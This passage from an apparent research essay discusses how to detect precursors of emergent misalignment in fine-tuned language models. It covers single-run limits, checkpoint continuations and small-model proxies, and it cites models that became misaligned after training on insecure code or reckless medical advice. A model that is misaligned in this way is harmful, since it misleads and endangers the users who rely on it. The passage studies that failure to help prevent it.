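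Some of the information that predicts a failure may exist before training starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations on the test prompts to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. Like a score at the start of an agent's run, these activations come before the failure but don't show a change inside the model.

### When only one run exists

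The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. From a single run, a researcher can conclude that a score changed and, if the behavioural test was equally precise, that it changed before the behaviour did. Estimating how often the same change occurs without a transition requires more runs. A plot of the run's path is no substitute, because even a random walk appears to turn halfway. A claim of critical slowing down also needs comparison runs. A finding from one run is therefore a case study, best used as a prediction for the next run.

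Saved checkpoints allow a partial test, much like continuing an agent's run from a saved state. The researcher can continue training several times from a checkpoint before the internal change and several times from one between the change and the transition, reshuffling the data each time. If all the continuations use harmless data, comparing how often the transition occurs in each set would show whether the change had already made it likely. The continuations share the same history, so they provide evidence only about this run.

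Another option is to study smaller models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) examines training runs that become unstable at large scale even though the same settings work at smaller scales. Two known instabilities, one in the attention layers and one in the model's output, also appeared in small models when the learning rate was high, and the remedies used at large scale worked there too. In two cases, an instability could be predicted before it emerged by tracking how the size of activations and gradients changed with model size.

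Here the models differ in scale, so this is not a precursor within a single run either. But each small model is a separate run, and researchers can write down their prediction before they train the large one. The large run then tests that prediction on new data, though it provides only one result.

Whether small runs can help test precursors of emergent misalignment probably depends on the training data. When models were trained on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment on both seeds only in those with more than 200 billion parameters, so small models might never show the transition. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, so small runs on that data could supply the repeated transitions that a large one cannot.
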